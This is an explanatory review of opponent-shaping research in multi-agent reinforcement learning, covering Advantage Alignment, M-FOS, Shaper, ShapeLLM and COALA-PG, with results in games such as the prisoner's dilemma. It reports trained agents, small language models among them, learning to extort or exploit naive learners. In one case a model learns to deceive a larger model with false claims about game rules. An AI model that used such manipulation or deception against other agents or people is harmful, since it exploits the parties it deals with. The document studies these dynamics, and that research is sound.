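*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* also proves that LOQA's shaping term is the same as the one in its formula, except that LOQA multiplies each past advantage by one minus the probability of the co-player's action, so likely actions count for less. It also proves that the new term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, because the advantages there are zero. The method therefore does not push agents away from an equilibrium, whereas LOLA does in the Tandem game. This also holds for bad equilibria, including mutual defection.

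The third result, that LOLA also multiplies the two players' advantages, is weaker. The proof requires the gradients of the log-probabilities of all actions to be independent, which is impossible because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The proof also expands the term that LookAhead uses and the original LOLA leaves out. The resemblance is informative, but the theorem does not establish that LOLA and Advantage Alignment are equivalent.

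### Coin Game, negotiation and Harvest

In the negotiation game, two agents repeatedly divide items that are worth 5 to one of them and 1 to the other. Each states how much it wants, and if the claims exceed the supply, the agents split the supply in proportion to their claims. Both do best if each item goes to whoever values it more, but each gains by claiming everything.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2025), the version submitted for conference review, gives the average returns for each pairing, with the first agent's return listed first.

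| Pair | Coin Game | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Two defectors | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 0.28, 0.28 | 0.35, 0.35 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.44, 0.39 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | −0.08, 0.15 | 0.28, 0.34 |
| Cooperator and defector | −0.27, 0.63 | 0.25, 0.55 |

Advantage Alignment resists exploitation in both games, and in the Coin Game it is about as good as LOQA. In the negotiation game, two Advantage Alignment agents playing each other achieve only a quarter of the possible gain over mutual defection, which falls short of the researchers' claim that their agents solve the dilemma. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards did slightly better with each other, at 0.36, but a defector could exploit them. Training was unstable, so Duque and colleagues used each run's best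 saved policy rather than its last.

The paper's largest test used Melting Pot's version of Harvest, in which seven players each see part of the map as raw pixels. With more than two players, the formula adds up the advantages of all co-players. In the test scenario, five copies of the trained agent shared the map with two greedy bots. Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 on the suite's usual scale, where an agent trained directly on the scenario scores 1. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard gradient method on which this version builds, scored 0.94, and PPO with summed rewards 0.39. These scores come from the best of ten runs, as in the Melting Pot contest, so they do not measure how often training succeeds.

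The weight β changed what the agents learned. At β = 0.5, agents in most runs ate apples as fast as possible. At β = 2, they walked around the map and left some apples on every bush, which gave the highest group return but let greedy bots exploit them. Agents trained with β = 1 scored best. Each guarded a bush and used its beam on anyone who approached. This policy preserves the apples partly by keeping others away, as the independent learners in the original Harvest experiments did.

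### A climate-investment model

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied the method to InvestESG, a simulation of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Each year, companies decide what share of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors choose which companies to fund. The probability of each kind of disaster (heat, heavy rain or drought) is

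P = μt / (1 + λU) + P₀

where t is the time, U is everything the companies have spent on mitigation so far, and λ is how effective that spending is.

The standard model is not much of a dilemma. Even investors who cared about almost nothing except companies' environmental and social record produced about the same outcome as selfish ones. A proof for a simplified version shows that the result depends on λ, which sets how effective mitigation is. If mitigation is too ineffective, it is a waste for everyone, and if it is effective enough, each company pays for it out of self-interest. A dilemma exists only between these two cases. The experiments therefore use a λ 70 times the standard value, at which different incentives led to clearly different outcomes.

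In this modified model, Advantage Alignment agents produced more total wealth than PPO agents with any of the tested incentives. They reduced the final risk to 0.48, the lowest possible level, while spending the least on mitigation. They spent only when the risk was rising and divided the cost among themselves. PPO agents without environmental incentives spent more, and erratically, rather than free-riding as one would expect in a social dilemma. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from better timing and coordination.

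PPO agents trained on summed rewards fell behind once there were more than two companies and two investors, probably because having more agents makes it harder to tell whose action caused a shared reward. The factor of 70 limits how well these results apply to real climate policy, since the original λ was calibrated to estimates of the cost of limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

### Training language models

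Piche and colleagues tested whether language models, which learn human norms of cooperation from text, avoid the usual slide into defection. They do not. When the researchers trained small open models from several families with ordinary reinforcement learning, each for its own reward, all of them ended up greedy in three games:

- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma.** The actions are called A and B so that the model cannot simply recall the game.
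- **Split No-Comm.** Two players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and know each other's values.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Two players divide ten coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and coins are worth 10 to the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages before making their claims.

In Trust-and-Split, the greedy models told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins anyway.

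Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a language model. They estimated advantages without a second network that predicts returns, because such networks tend to work badly at this scale. Instead, they had the model play several complete games from the same random seed and compared each game's return with the average of the others, so that the effect of random starting conditions cancels out. The model also played half its games against earlier versions of itself.

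The average payoffs per round with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, were as follows. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators are models trained on summed rewards, and the defectors are trained on their own rewards.

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
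| Advantage Alignment and defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

In both games, two Advantage Alignment agents achieved on average roughly 60% of the possible gain over mutual defection, but two of the eight runs in each game stayed at the level of defectors. Removing the alignment term lowered payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma from 2.96 to 1.0, the payoff of mutual defection. Playing against earlier versions was essential in Split No-Comm, and comparing games from the same seed was essential in Trust-and-Split. Instructing the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not reliably in the other two games.

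The most convincing test was to freeze a model and train a new one to earn as much as possible against it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, the new model learned to cheat. For instance, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up its coins. A new model trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate, as it should if cooperation is the best response to that agent.

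The method did not transfer easily to another model. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo3 7B broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text.

### What the method assumes about the co-player

The formula depends on the assumption that co-players choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. No one has shown that language models do this, and ordinary gradient learners do so only roughly. The experiment with frozen agents suggests that this gap matters less than it might seem. The assumption is needed to derive the training rule, but the finished policy works by reciprocity, which can influence any co-player that seeks reward and responds to how others treat it, though not one that never adapts.

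The need to know the co-player's advantages is a more serious restriction. In all of these experiments, the agents trained with copies or past versions of themselves, so the researchers could compute both players' rewards. In the negotiation game, Duque and colleagues made the values public, because Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had an unfair edge over PPO. Agents need this information only during training, but competing companies would be unlikely to share it. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that a LOQA agent could estimate its co-player's values instead, although their experiments use the real ones.

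Errors in the value estimates can also produce cooperation by themselves. While agents are improving, their estimates lag behind, so results tend to exceed them and past advantages are positive on average. The formula then adds a share of the co-players' advantages to every action, whether or not they have cooperated. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues argue that this early bias helps keep agents out of mutual defection and fades as the estimates catch up. If they are right, some of the method's success comes from temporary generosity rather than reciprocity. This bias can't explain the results with language models, because there the comparison between games replaces the lagging estimates.

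Training with copies also leaves open whether two independently trained agents would recognise each other's way of cooperating. Piche and colleagues always paired agents from the same numbered run, so they did not test this. LOLA failed at it in the uneven games of Stastny and colleagues.

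## M-FOS, Shaper and ShapeLLM: learning to steer an opponent over many updates

LOLA and its successors build an assumption about how the co-player learns into the formula for their own updates. An agent could instead discover this through experience. In Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), Lu and colleagues have one agent, the shaper, play against a learner through a long stretch of the learner's training, then repeat the process with new learners. The shaper learns to maximise its total reward over each stretch. It can therefore give up reward early to teach the learner a habit that brings the shaper more reward later, whereas LOLA considers only the learner's next update.

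### The opponent's training as one long game

M-FOS wraps a second game around the first. The inner game is the one the agents actually play, such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The outer game, or meta-game, has one move per episode of the inner game. Its state consists of all players' current policies. The shaper's move is to choose its own policy for the next episode, and its reward is the return from that episode. Over a series of episodes numbered t, the shaper maximises

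J = Σₜ V¹(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ), where θ²ₜ₊₁ = f(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ)

Here f is the opponent's learning rule. The shaper does not need to know or differentiate f, just as a program learning to play a video game does not need the game's code. The opponent still changes with every update, but those changes are now part of how the outer game works. The shaper is the only player in that game, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

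One series of episodes is a trial. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a trial goes as follows:

1. Both players start with random memory-one policies (five numbers each).
2. The two policies play one episode. The researchers calculate the returns exactly, so they do not need to simulate individual rounds.
3. The opponent updates its five numbers by its own learning rule.
4. The shaper's neural network reads the five numbers that each player used in that episode and outputs the shaper's five numbers for the next one.
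5. After 100 repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the trial ends. Only now do the weights of the shaper's network change, to increase its total return over a trial.

For the last step, Lu and colleagues tried PPO and a genetic algorithm, which makes many randomly altered copies of the network and keeps the best. The shaper in this version is given its opponent's exact policy, but not the opponent's learning rule or rewards. In the Coin Game, it observes only how the last episode went.

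### What M-FOS learned to do

The table gives average rewards, with the shaper's first. M-MAML is a comparison method that learns a good starting policy and then updates it like a naive learner.

| Opponent | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | 0.20, −0.20 | 0.97, −1.03 |
| LOLA | −0.73, −2.09 | 0.19, −0.19 | −0.94, 0.87 |
| M-MAML | −0.67, −1.86 | 0.22, −0.22 | 0.86, −1.08 |

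M-FOS exploited its opponent in every case but one. In the prisoner's dilemma, it scored above −1, the payoff for mutual cooperation, against all three opponents. No other method did so against any opponent. The naive learner scored slightly lower against M-FOS than the −1.98 it gets against another naive learner.

A player can always secure −2 by defecting. If the opponent gets at least that much, the shaper can get at most −0.5, by cooperating in half the rounds and defecting in the rest while the opponent always cooperates. The naive learner fell below −2 because its updates are too small to adapt to M-FOS's policy changes in time. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner mostly cooperates, then switches back and forth between an extortion-like policy and plain defection.

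To remove this advantage, Lu and colleagues built an opponent that is given the shaper's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best response. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 against it, with a policy close to the extortion that Press and Dyson described. Their extortioner with factor 3 also gets −0.71 against a co-player that always cooperates.

The exception in the table is chicken against LOLA. LOLA usually goes straight from its first update on, and a shaper with a random starting policy then has to swerve. When M-FOS could also learn its starting policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

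For each pairing, the table shows the better result from two training methods, a genetic algorithm and PPO. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper learned to exploit LOLA when trained with the genetic algorithm. With PPO, the scores were −1.03 and −1.02, close to mutual cooperation. A shaper may therefore fail to learn to exploit LOLA, depending on how it is trained.

*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that training M-FOS against naive learners commonly leads to exploitation, while training two shapers against each other leads to reciprocity.

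### Shaper: one network with two kinds of memory

M-FOS can easily output five probabilities, but not the thousands of weights in a neural network policy. For the Coin Game, it therefore uses two networks. An outer network reads the last episode and outputs a short list of numbers, which an inner network takes as extra input while it plays. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) replaced the pair with a single network, called Shaper.

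A shaper has to remember two things, history and context. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, and an agent needs it to reward or punish the co-player's recent moves. Context is what has happened across the episodes of a trial, and it shows how the co-player is changing as it learns. Shaper is a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. Such networks normally clear this memory after each episode, but Shaper clears it only after each trial, so the same memory holds both history and context.

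Two tests show how context helps Shaper. In the first, the co-player in a prisoner's dilemma stopped learning after two episodes. From then on, the best response is to stop teaching it and exploit its fixed policy. Shaper adapted to the change and averaged −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version without context. The second test used matching pennies with episodes of only two rounds. Shaper won 0.5 per round, but a version that cleared its memory after each episode won nothing, because two rounds reveal too little about the co-player's current policy. With episodes of 100 rounds, both versions won 0.5, so a long enough history within one episode can replace context.

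The next table compares Shaper with M-FOS and the Good Shepherd, a 2022 method with a single network and no memory of its own. All three played against naive learners, and the shaper's reward comes first. The first two columns give rewards per round and the last two give rewards per episode.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
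| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 | 4.6, −3.4 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 | 3.1, 2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 | 5.4, −4.2 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| Naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.5, 0.3 | 5.6, 5.6 |

Shaper's score of −0.1 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma means it defected nearly all the time while the learner kept cooperating. But on the grid, both players did about four times as well as two naive learners.

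The grid game is based on one from Melting Pot. Two players with a limited view collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix a player holds sets its probability of cooperating. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive the corresponding payoff, and the coins return to the grid. Early in a trial, Shaper picks up most of the coins, especially the "defect" ones. The learner is left with mainly "cooperate" coins, earns some reward with them, and comes to prefer them. By the end, about 60% of the learner's coins and 40% of Shaper's are "cooperate" coins, compared with about 10% for two naive learners. Shaper steers the learner partly by limiting what it can try, which is impossible in a game that consists only of a payoff table.

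Training took about five days on eight GPUs for each method. The M-FOS scores for the Coin Game and the grid game come from evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and move towards those that raise the return of a whole trial. M-FOS did worse on the grid game when trained with PPO, scoring only 7.4.

### Two faults in the Coin Game

The Good Shepherd got the highest score in the Coin Game, although it has no memory of its co-player's actions. Khan and colleagues looked into this and concluded that the game is a poor test of shaping, for two reasons.

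First, a trained shaper moves so efficiently that it can take every coin before a new learner reaches one. The learner then never learns to play, and the shaper gets a high score without teaching it anything. Khan and colleagues recommend checking that a new learner can still learn against a skilled player that does no shaping. In their version of the game, new learners could do this once each player saw the grid centred on itself.

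The second fault is that an agent can often infer past moves from the current position. If both players and a coin are on the same square, the players have almost certainly just gone for the same coin, so one of them took a coin of the other's colour. An agent without memory can therefore punish defection by reacting to what it sees. This is harder in the prisoner's dilemma on a grid, where coins appear in random places and each player sees only part of the map.

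The second fault may also affect the Coin Game results of other methods, including LOQA and Advantage Alignment. A good score in that game shows that agents respond to each other, but it is weak evidence that they could do so in a game where they have to remember earlier events.

### ShapeLLM: memory in the prompt

Language models are transformers, which have no internal memory like Shaper's to carry from one episode to the next. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, therefore put the memory into the prompt. Their method, ShapeLLM, gives the shaper the rules of the game, the moves of the last round as history, and, as context, a count of how often each combination of moves has occurred in the trial so far, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". Using counts keeps the prompt short however long the trial lasts.

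Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from 2024. The opponent was a naive learner that saw only the rules and the last round. A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel:

1. In each round, both models answer with a single token, such as C or D. Any other answer brings a penalty and does not count as a round.
2. After 20 rounds, the episode ends and the opponent updates its weights with PPO, using only that episode.
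3. The next episode begins with the updated opponent, while the shaper keeps its weights and its counts.
4. After five episodes, the shaper updates its own weights with PPO to increase its total reward over the trial.

Training lasted 200 to 300 PPO epochs. The researchers used three games in which a shaper can gain at its opponent's expense and two in which it does best if both cooperate. The table gives the payoffs, with the shaper's first. The last row shows a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper gets 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation and the opponent's payoffs are unchanged.

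| Game (first action / second action) | Both choose first | Only opponent chooses second | Only shaper chooses second | Both choose second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Matching pennies (heads / tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Chicken (swerve / straight) | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |
| Stag Hunt (stag / hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
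| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 6, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

After training, each pair played 100 games. These are the average rewards per round over five random seeds (ten for the naive pairs in the last three games):

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
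| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned almost the maximum payoff of 4. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. The opponent could have secured a payoff of 1 by defecting. With these payoffs, a shaper can earn at most 3.67 against an opponent that gets at least 1, so the opponent was far from its best response.

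In Chicken, every run with two naive learners ended with one player swerving and the other going straight, and it was random which player swerved. The shaper went straight early in training and always got the better role. In the Stag Hunt, nine out of ten naive pairs settled for hare, the safe choice, while the shaper led its opponent to stag in every run.

### How robust are the results?

The letters that stand for the actions affect how a language model plays before training. Garcia Segura and colleagues used this to vary the opponent, searching all 325 pairs of capital letters for ones that made the model choose the first action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper exploited all of these opponents, averaging 3.97 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.98 in matching pennies and 2.98 in chicken. It did as well in games of 50 or 100 rounds as in games of 20.

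Changing the prompt had a larger effect. When the prompt showed the payoffs as a table, the shaper's reward in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50. When it listed the actions in reverse order, both models began by choosing the same action almost every time, and in some runs of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken they never tried anything else. The researchers had to add an exploration bonus in these two games, and the shaper then scored 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2.77 in chicken.

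This suggests another reason the opponent in the main experiment kept cooperating for almost no reward. A model that rarely defects gets little evidence that defecting would increase its reward. Some of the shaper's success may therefore come from the opponent's poor exploration.

The researchers also tested whether extra information alone explains the results. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the moves made in the current episode. That learner gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. It seemed to benefit in chicken, scoring 2.60 to 1.38, but when the opponent's actions were labelled with different letters, it got the worse role in every run, because the players' initial tendencies had decided the result.

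This test does not show how much of the effect comes from the shaper's slower learning. The shaper updated once for every five updates by its opponent, and in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken its learning rate was also a tenth of the opponent's. A player that hardly changes can gain an advantage simply because the other player has to adapt to it. The test does not measure this advantage, because its two naive learners had equal learning rates and updated equally often. A low learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, since in matching pennies the shaper's rate was more than twice its opponent's.

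Paper Notes' *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, an online summary of the 2026 conference version, mentions a further test in which shaping failed in the prisoner's dilemma when the shaper lost its memory of earlier episodes. If this is right, slow learning alone is not enough for shaping in that game. The summary also mentions successful runs with an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

### Exploiting learners or leading them to cooperate

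The same training method produces a shaper that helps its opponent in the Stag Hunt and exploits it in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, the shaper gets its highest payoff when its opponent does too, so a selfish shaper is good for both. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gets its highest payoff by defecting against a cooperator. The two players together got 4.06 per round in that game, about twice as much as under mutual defection, but nearly all of it went to the shaper.

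A designer can change this by altering the shaper's reward, as in the cooperative prisoner's dilemma. The opponent in that game could still gain by defecting, yet it learned to cooperate and earned 2.86 instead of 1. Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes a similar experiment in which M-FOS maximised the average reward of both players and led every opponent tested to full mutual cooperation.

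Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding their shaper for the sum of both payoffs, but found that the equilibrium shifts to the shaper cooperating and the opponent defecting. In a single round, such a shaper does better by cooperating whatever the opponent does, so the opponent can defect without losing the shaper's cooperation. A shaper that plans over a whole trial can avoid this by making its cooperation conditional on the opponent's, since mutual cooperation gives the highest sum.

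Changing the reward has the same weakness as the guilt term in Cleanup, because an agent's owner would earn more with a selfish shaper. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects shapers to extort weaker learners whenever they can, and concludes that naive learning and LOLA are unsafe for real-world use. The grid version of the prisoner's dilemma is a partial counterexample. All the shapers there were selfish, but their co-players also gained, and M-FOS and the Good Shepherd earned less than the learners they shaped.

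The Foundation suggests that developers could defend their agents by training them against shapers, or that agents could detect extortion and then refuse to play or report it. People sometimes accept a loss to punish an extortioner, but none of the agents trained against M-FOS learned to do this, except possibly M-FOS itself. Training against ever stronger shapers would also favour whoever can afford the most computing power.

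These experiments are far from the situations that would make such defences necessary. ShapeLLM's models are tiny by current standards and answer with one token, so they cannot reason about the other player's motives, negotiate or make threats. The opponent always learns by the same naive rule. ShapeLLM's players also start from the base model only once, at the start of training, and the final games pair each shaper with the opponent it trained with. M-FOS and Shaper face a new learner in every trial, which better tests whether a shaper can steer one it has not played before.

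Willi (2026), in *Intelligent Interaction at Scale*, points out that LOLA can shape a co-player as they play but requires access to its internals. Shaper does not need this access, but it has to train with co-players that learn in much the same way as those it meets later.

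## Cooperation in mixed groups of learners: COALA-PG and in-context inference

A shaper that trains against naive learners usually learns to exploit them, as M-FOS and ShapeLLM did in the prisoner's dilemma. But two shapers that train against each other can end up cooperating, and so can two LOLA agents. Meulemans and colleagues argue that both results arise because attempts at extortion turn into cooperation when both players make them. They also introduced COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), a method for training shapers whose policies are neural networks.

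A learning-aware agent, in their terms, is a shaper of the M-FOS kind, which maximises its total reward over a whole trial.

### How extortion leads to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues began with memory-one policies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where they could calculate every gradient exactly. They added 2 to the standard payoffs, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0. The policies that the learning-aware agents learned depended on their training partners.

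| Co-players in training | Result for learning-aware agents |
|---|---|
| Naive learners | Extortion |
| Naive learners, then another learning-aware agent | Cooperation with each other |
| Both kinds throughout | Cooperation with each other |
| Only other learning-aware agents | Mutual defection |

Against naive learners, the agents learned extortion even when they started as pure defectors. The policies from 64 runs were close to the extortion policies Press and Dyson derived. An exact match was unlikely because the agents maximised their reward over the learner's whole training, not just at the end.

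The extortion policy with factor 3 shows why two extortioners come to cooperate. It cooperates with probability 5/7 after its co-player cooperates, and never after its co-player defects. A co-player that cooperates in one more round loses 1 point, but gains a 5/7 chance of a cooperative move worth 2 points, for an expected net gain of 10/7 − 1 = 3/7. A higher extortion factor lowers this probability, but it always stays above ½, so cooperating raises the co-player's expected score against any extortioner. Two extortioners still fall into mutual defection at first, but both now have a selfish reason to cooperate more, and ordinary learning leads them to do so.

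Agents that train only with other learning-aware agents do not learn to cooperate. Neither player's weights change during a trial, so neither can observe the other learning or influence what it learns. With memory-one policies, their gradient is then exactly that of a naive learner, and they defect as naive learners do.

In a mixed group, agents face both pressures at once. Naive learners make it profitable to reward cooperation and punish defection, which moves agents away from mutual defection and towards extortion. Other learning-aware agents also reward cooperation and punish defection, so cooperating with them is profitable.

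Mutual defection is not an equilibrium in such a group. An agent that always defects can earn more by sometimes cooperating after a naive learner has done so, because this teaches the learner to cooperate more often. Agents that started with a 1% chance of cooperating eventually cooperated fully. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either, since small departures from it shape naive learners faster. The policies that agents reached from tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with each other.

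### The COALA-PG gradient

In larger games, a shaper has to estimate its gradient from play, which is difficult because of how naive learners update. To reduce noise, a naive learner plays a minibatch of B games in parallel and averages over them before updating. A single action by the shaper therefore changes the learner only about 1/B as much as it would if the learner used that game alone. But the updated learner then plays in all B games, so this small effect occurs in each of them.

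COALA-PG is the policy gradient of the shaper's average return per game, derived with this in mind:

∇J = E [ Σ ∇ log π(aᵇₜ | hᵇₜ) · (Nᵇₜ/B + L̄ₜ) ]

The sum runs over all games b and all steps t of the trial. The shaper's action is aᵇₜ, and hᵇₜ is everything it has observed in that game, including earlier episodes. Nᵇₜ is the remaining reward in that game's current episode. L̄ₜ is the reward from all later episodes, averaged over the B games.

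Averaging later rewards over all the games captures an action's effect on games in which it did not occur. Summing the terms, rather than averaging them as ordinary implementations do, keeps the signal from vanishing when B is large. Dividing the current reward by B puts it on the same scale as the later ones.

M-FOS leaves out this division and uses Nᵇₜ + L̄ₜ. Suppose that the shaper loses 1 point now by cooperating, and would gain 3 points in later episodes from a learner that used only this game. With B = 16, the shaper gains 3/16 of a point in each of the 16 games, or 3 points in all, so cooperating yields a net gain of 2 points. COALA-PG gives the action a weight of −1/16 + 3/16 = +1/8. M-FOS gives it −1 + 3/16 ≈ −0.81, so the shaper learns to defect. Under M-FOS, the larger the minibatch, the more the immediate loss outweighs the benefit of shaping. Measurements during training confirmed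 this imbalance. A simpler method that treats each game separately has the same fault.

COALA-PG needs no second derivatives and no access to the co-player's weights or learning rule, but it requires a label for the co-player's type during training. When the co-player is another learning-aware agent, the parallel games do not affect each other, so the training program switches to the ordinary policy gradient. The policy does not receive the label and has to infer the co-player's type from the moves.

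### Networks in the prisoner's dilemma

Meulemans and colleagues then trained recurrent networks that keep their memory for the whole trial. Each trial had 20 episodes of 10 rounds, with 16 games in parallel. The naive learners used the same kind of network, but cleared its memory after each episode.

When trained only against naive learners, COALA-PG agents rarely defected at the start of a trial, which taught the learner to cooperate, and then exploited it towards the end. Agents trained with the M-FOS weighting defected from the start and earned less.

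In the mixed group, three quarters of the co-players were naive. COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, while agents trained with the M-FOS weighting ended up defecting. COALA-PG agents also defected when there were no naive learners, as in the exact calculations. When a COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent trained together, along with naive learners, they averaged 0.850 and 0.853 respectively against each other, close to the 1 for full cooperation. These results come from five random seeds.

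The comparison tests M-FOS's weighting, not the original system, because the researchers took the formula from its public code and applied it to their own single network. Lu and colleagues obtained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with exact returns, where the minibatch problem does not arise.

### CleanUp-lite

CleanUp-lite reduces Melting Pot's Cleanup to two players on a 5 × 4 grid, with a river in one outer column and an orchard in the other. A new patch of dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35 per step, or about once every three steps. While there is room in the orchard, a new apple appears with probability

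1 − min(1, P/3)

where P is the number of dirt patches. A clean river therefore yields an apple on every step, one patch lowers the chance to two thirds, and three patches stop growth. Each episode starts with three patches and no apples. Players clean a patch or pick an apple by stepping onto it, and only apples earn a point. A player can also zap a co-player within two cells, which succeeds 90% of the time and freezes the target for five steps.

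COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with the M-FOS weighting, both against naive learners and in a mixed group. They led naive learners to zap less and do more of the cleaning. The learners were exploited in that they did more than their share of the work, but they still earned more than they did with shapers trained by the other methods. In the mixed group, COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more fairly between themselves and zapped each other less than agents trained by the other methods.

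A naive learner starting from random weights would have taken too long to learn the game, so the naive learners in the mixed group began each trial as copies of the current learning-aware agents. The experiment shows that the method works when actions extend over many steps, but the learners it shaped were already competent players.

### Why LOLA cooperates only with a short look-ahead

The same two pressures explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates one or more steps of its co-player's learning, starting from the co-player's actual policy. If it simulates only a few steps, the simulated player still behaves much like the real one, which is itself a LOLA agent attempting extortion. The gradient then includes both the incentive to shape a learner and the incentive to cooperate with an extortioner.

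After many simulated steps, the imagined player differs greatly from the real one and behaves like any naive learner. Each agent then has only the incentive to shape the other, so both learn to extort and neither concedes.

Meulemans and colleagues tested this in the prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients and 64 random seeds. Pairs with a short look-ahead cooperated, while pairs with a long one earned little. They then froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and let a new naive learner train against it. The learner ended up in unfair cooperation, so the frozen policy was practicing extortion rather than always defecting. Adding the naive gradient, which treats the co-player as it currently is, improved the results for long look-aheads. At 20 steps, the naive gradient made up 60% of the mixture.

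This is a different reason for LOLA's limits than its false assumption that its co-player is a naive learner. That assumption matters more when LOLA simulates more of the co-player's learning, and the results get worse. The researchers think COALA-PG agents would probably extort LOLA agents too, because LOLA learns as fast as a naive learner and cannot observe a COALA-PG agent's slower updates.

### Learning within a single game

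COALA-PG still divides the group into naive learners that update often and learning-aware agents that update rarely. A later paper from the same Google team, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026), removes this division. It replaces the naive learner's weight updates with in-context learning, in which a network adapts to its co-player from the history of play while its weights stay fixed. An agent that adapts this way can be shaped during a game and can also learn to shape others through its own weight updates between games.

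Each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, with the same payoffs as before. In half of its games the co-player is another learning agent, and in the other half it is a memory-one policy whose five probabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent is not told which it is facing. It has a reason to find out, because the best response differs among the random policies. For example, cooperating is the better response to about one in eight of the policies that react only to the agent's last move.

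The researchers used two training methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy-gradient method. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which they introduce, trains a network to predict actions, observations and rewards, starting with 200,000 games between random policies. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimates each action's value Q. It then plays action a with probability proportional to

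p(a) · exp(β Q(a))

where p(a) is the network's own prediction of what the agent will do, and β determines how strongly the estimated values change it. The new games become training data for the next version of the network.

With either method, agents learned to cooperate with each other across 10 random seeds. Two changes to the training led to mutual defection instead:

- **Identifying the co-player.** At the start of each game, agents received either the random policy's exact probabilities or a marker showing that the co-player was another learner.
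- **Removing the random policies.** Agents played only against another learner. For PPI, random action sequences also replaced the games between random policies in the initial training data.

These changes probably work in much the same way. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can keep a separate policy for that case, unaffected by what it learns from the random policies. Games between learners then present the ordinary problem of two naive learners. Without the label, the habit of testing and adapting to the co-player carries over to these games and makes each agent open to influence.

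### From best response to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues then built up the proposed mechanism one step at a time, using PPI agents:

1. They trained an agent only against random policies. Tested against particular fixed policies, it found the best response within a game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting the way it adapted during the game.
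3. They took two of these extortioners and trained them against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation within a game, and their weight updates then reinforced the change until both cooperated.

This is stronger evidence than the cooperation in the full experiment, because each step produces the behaviour that the next one needs. The extortion in the second step was fairly mild. The extortioner earned about 0.9 points per round, which was more than its opponent earned but less than the 1 point it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation.

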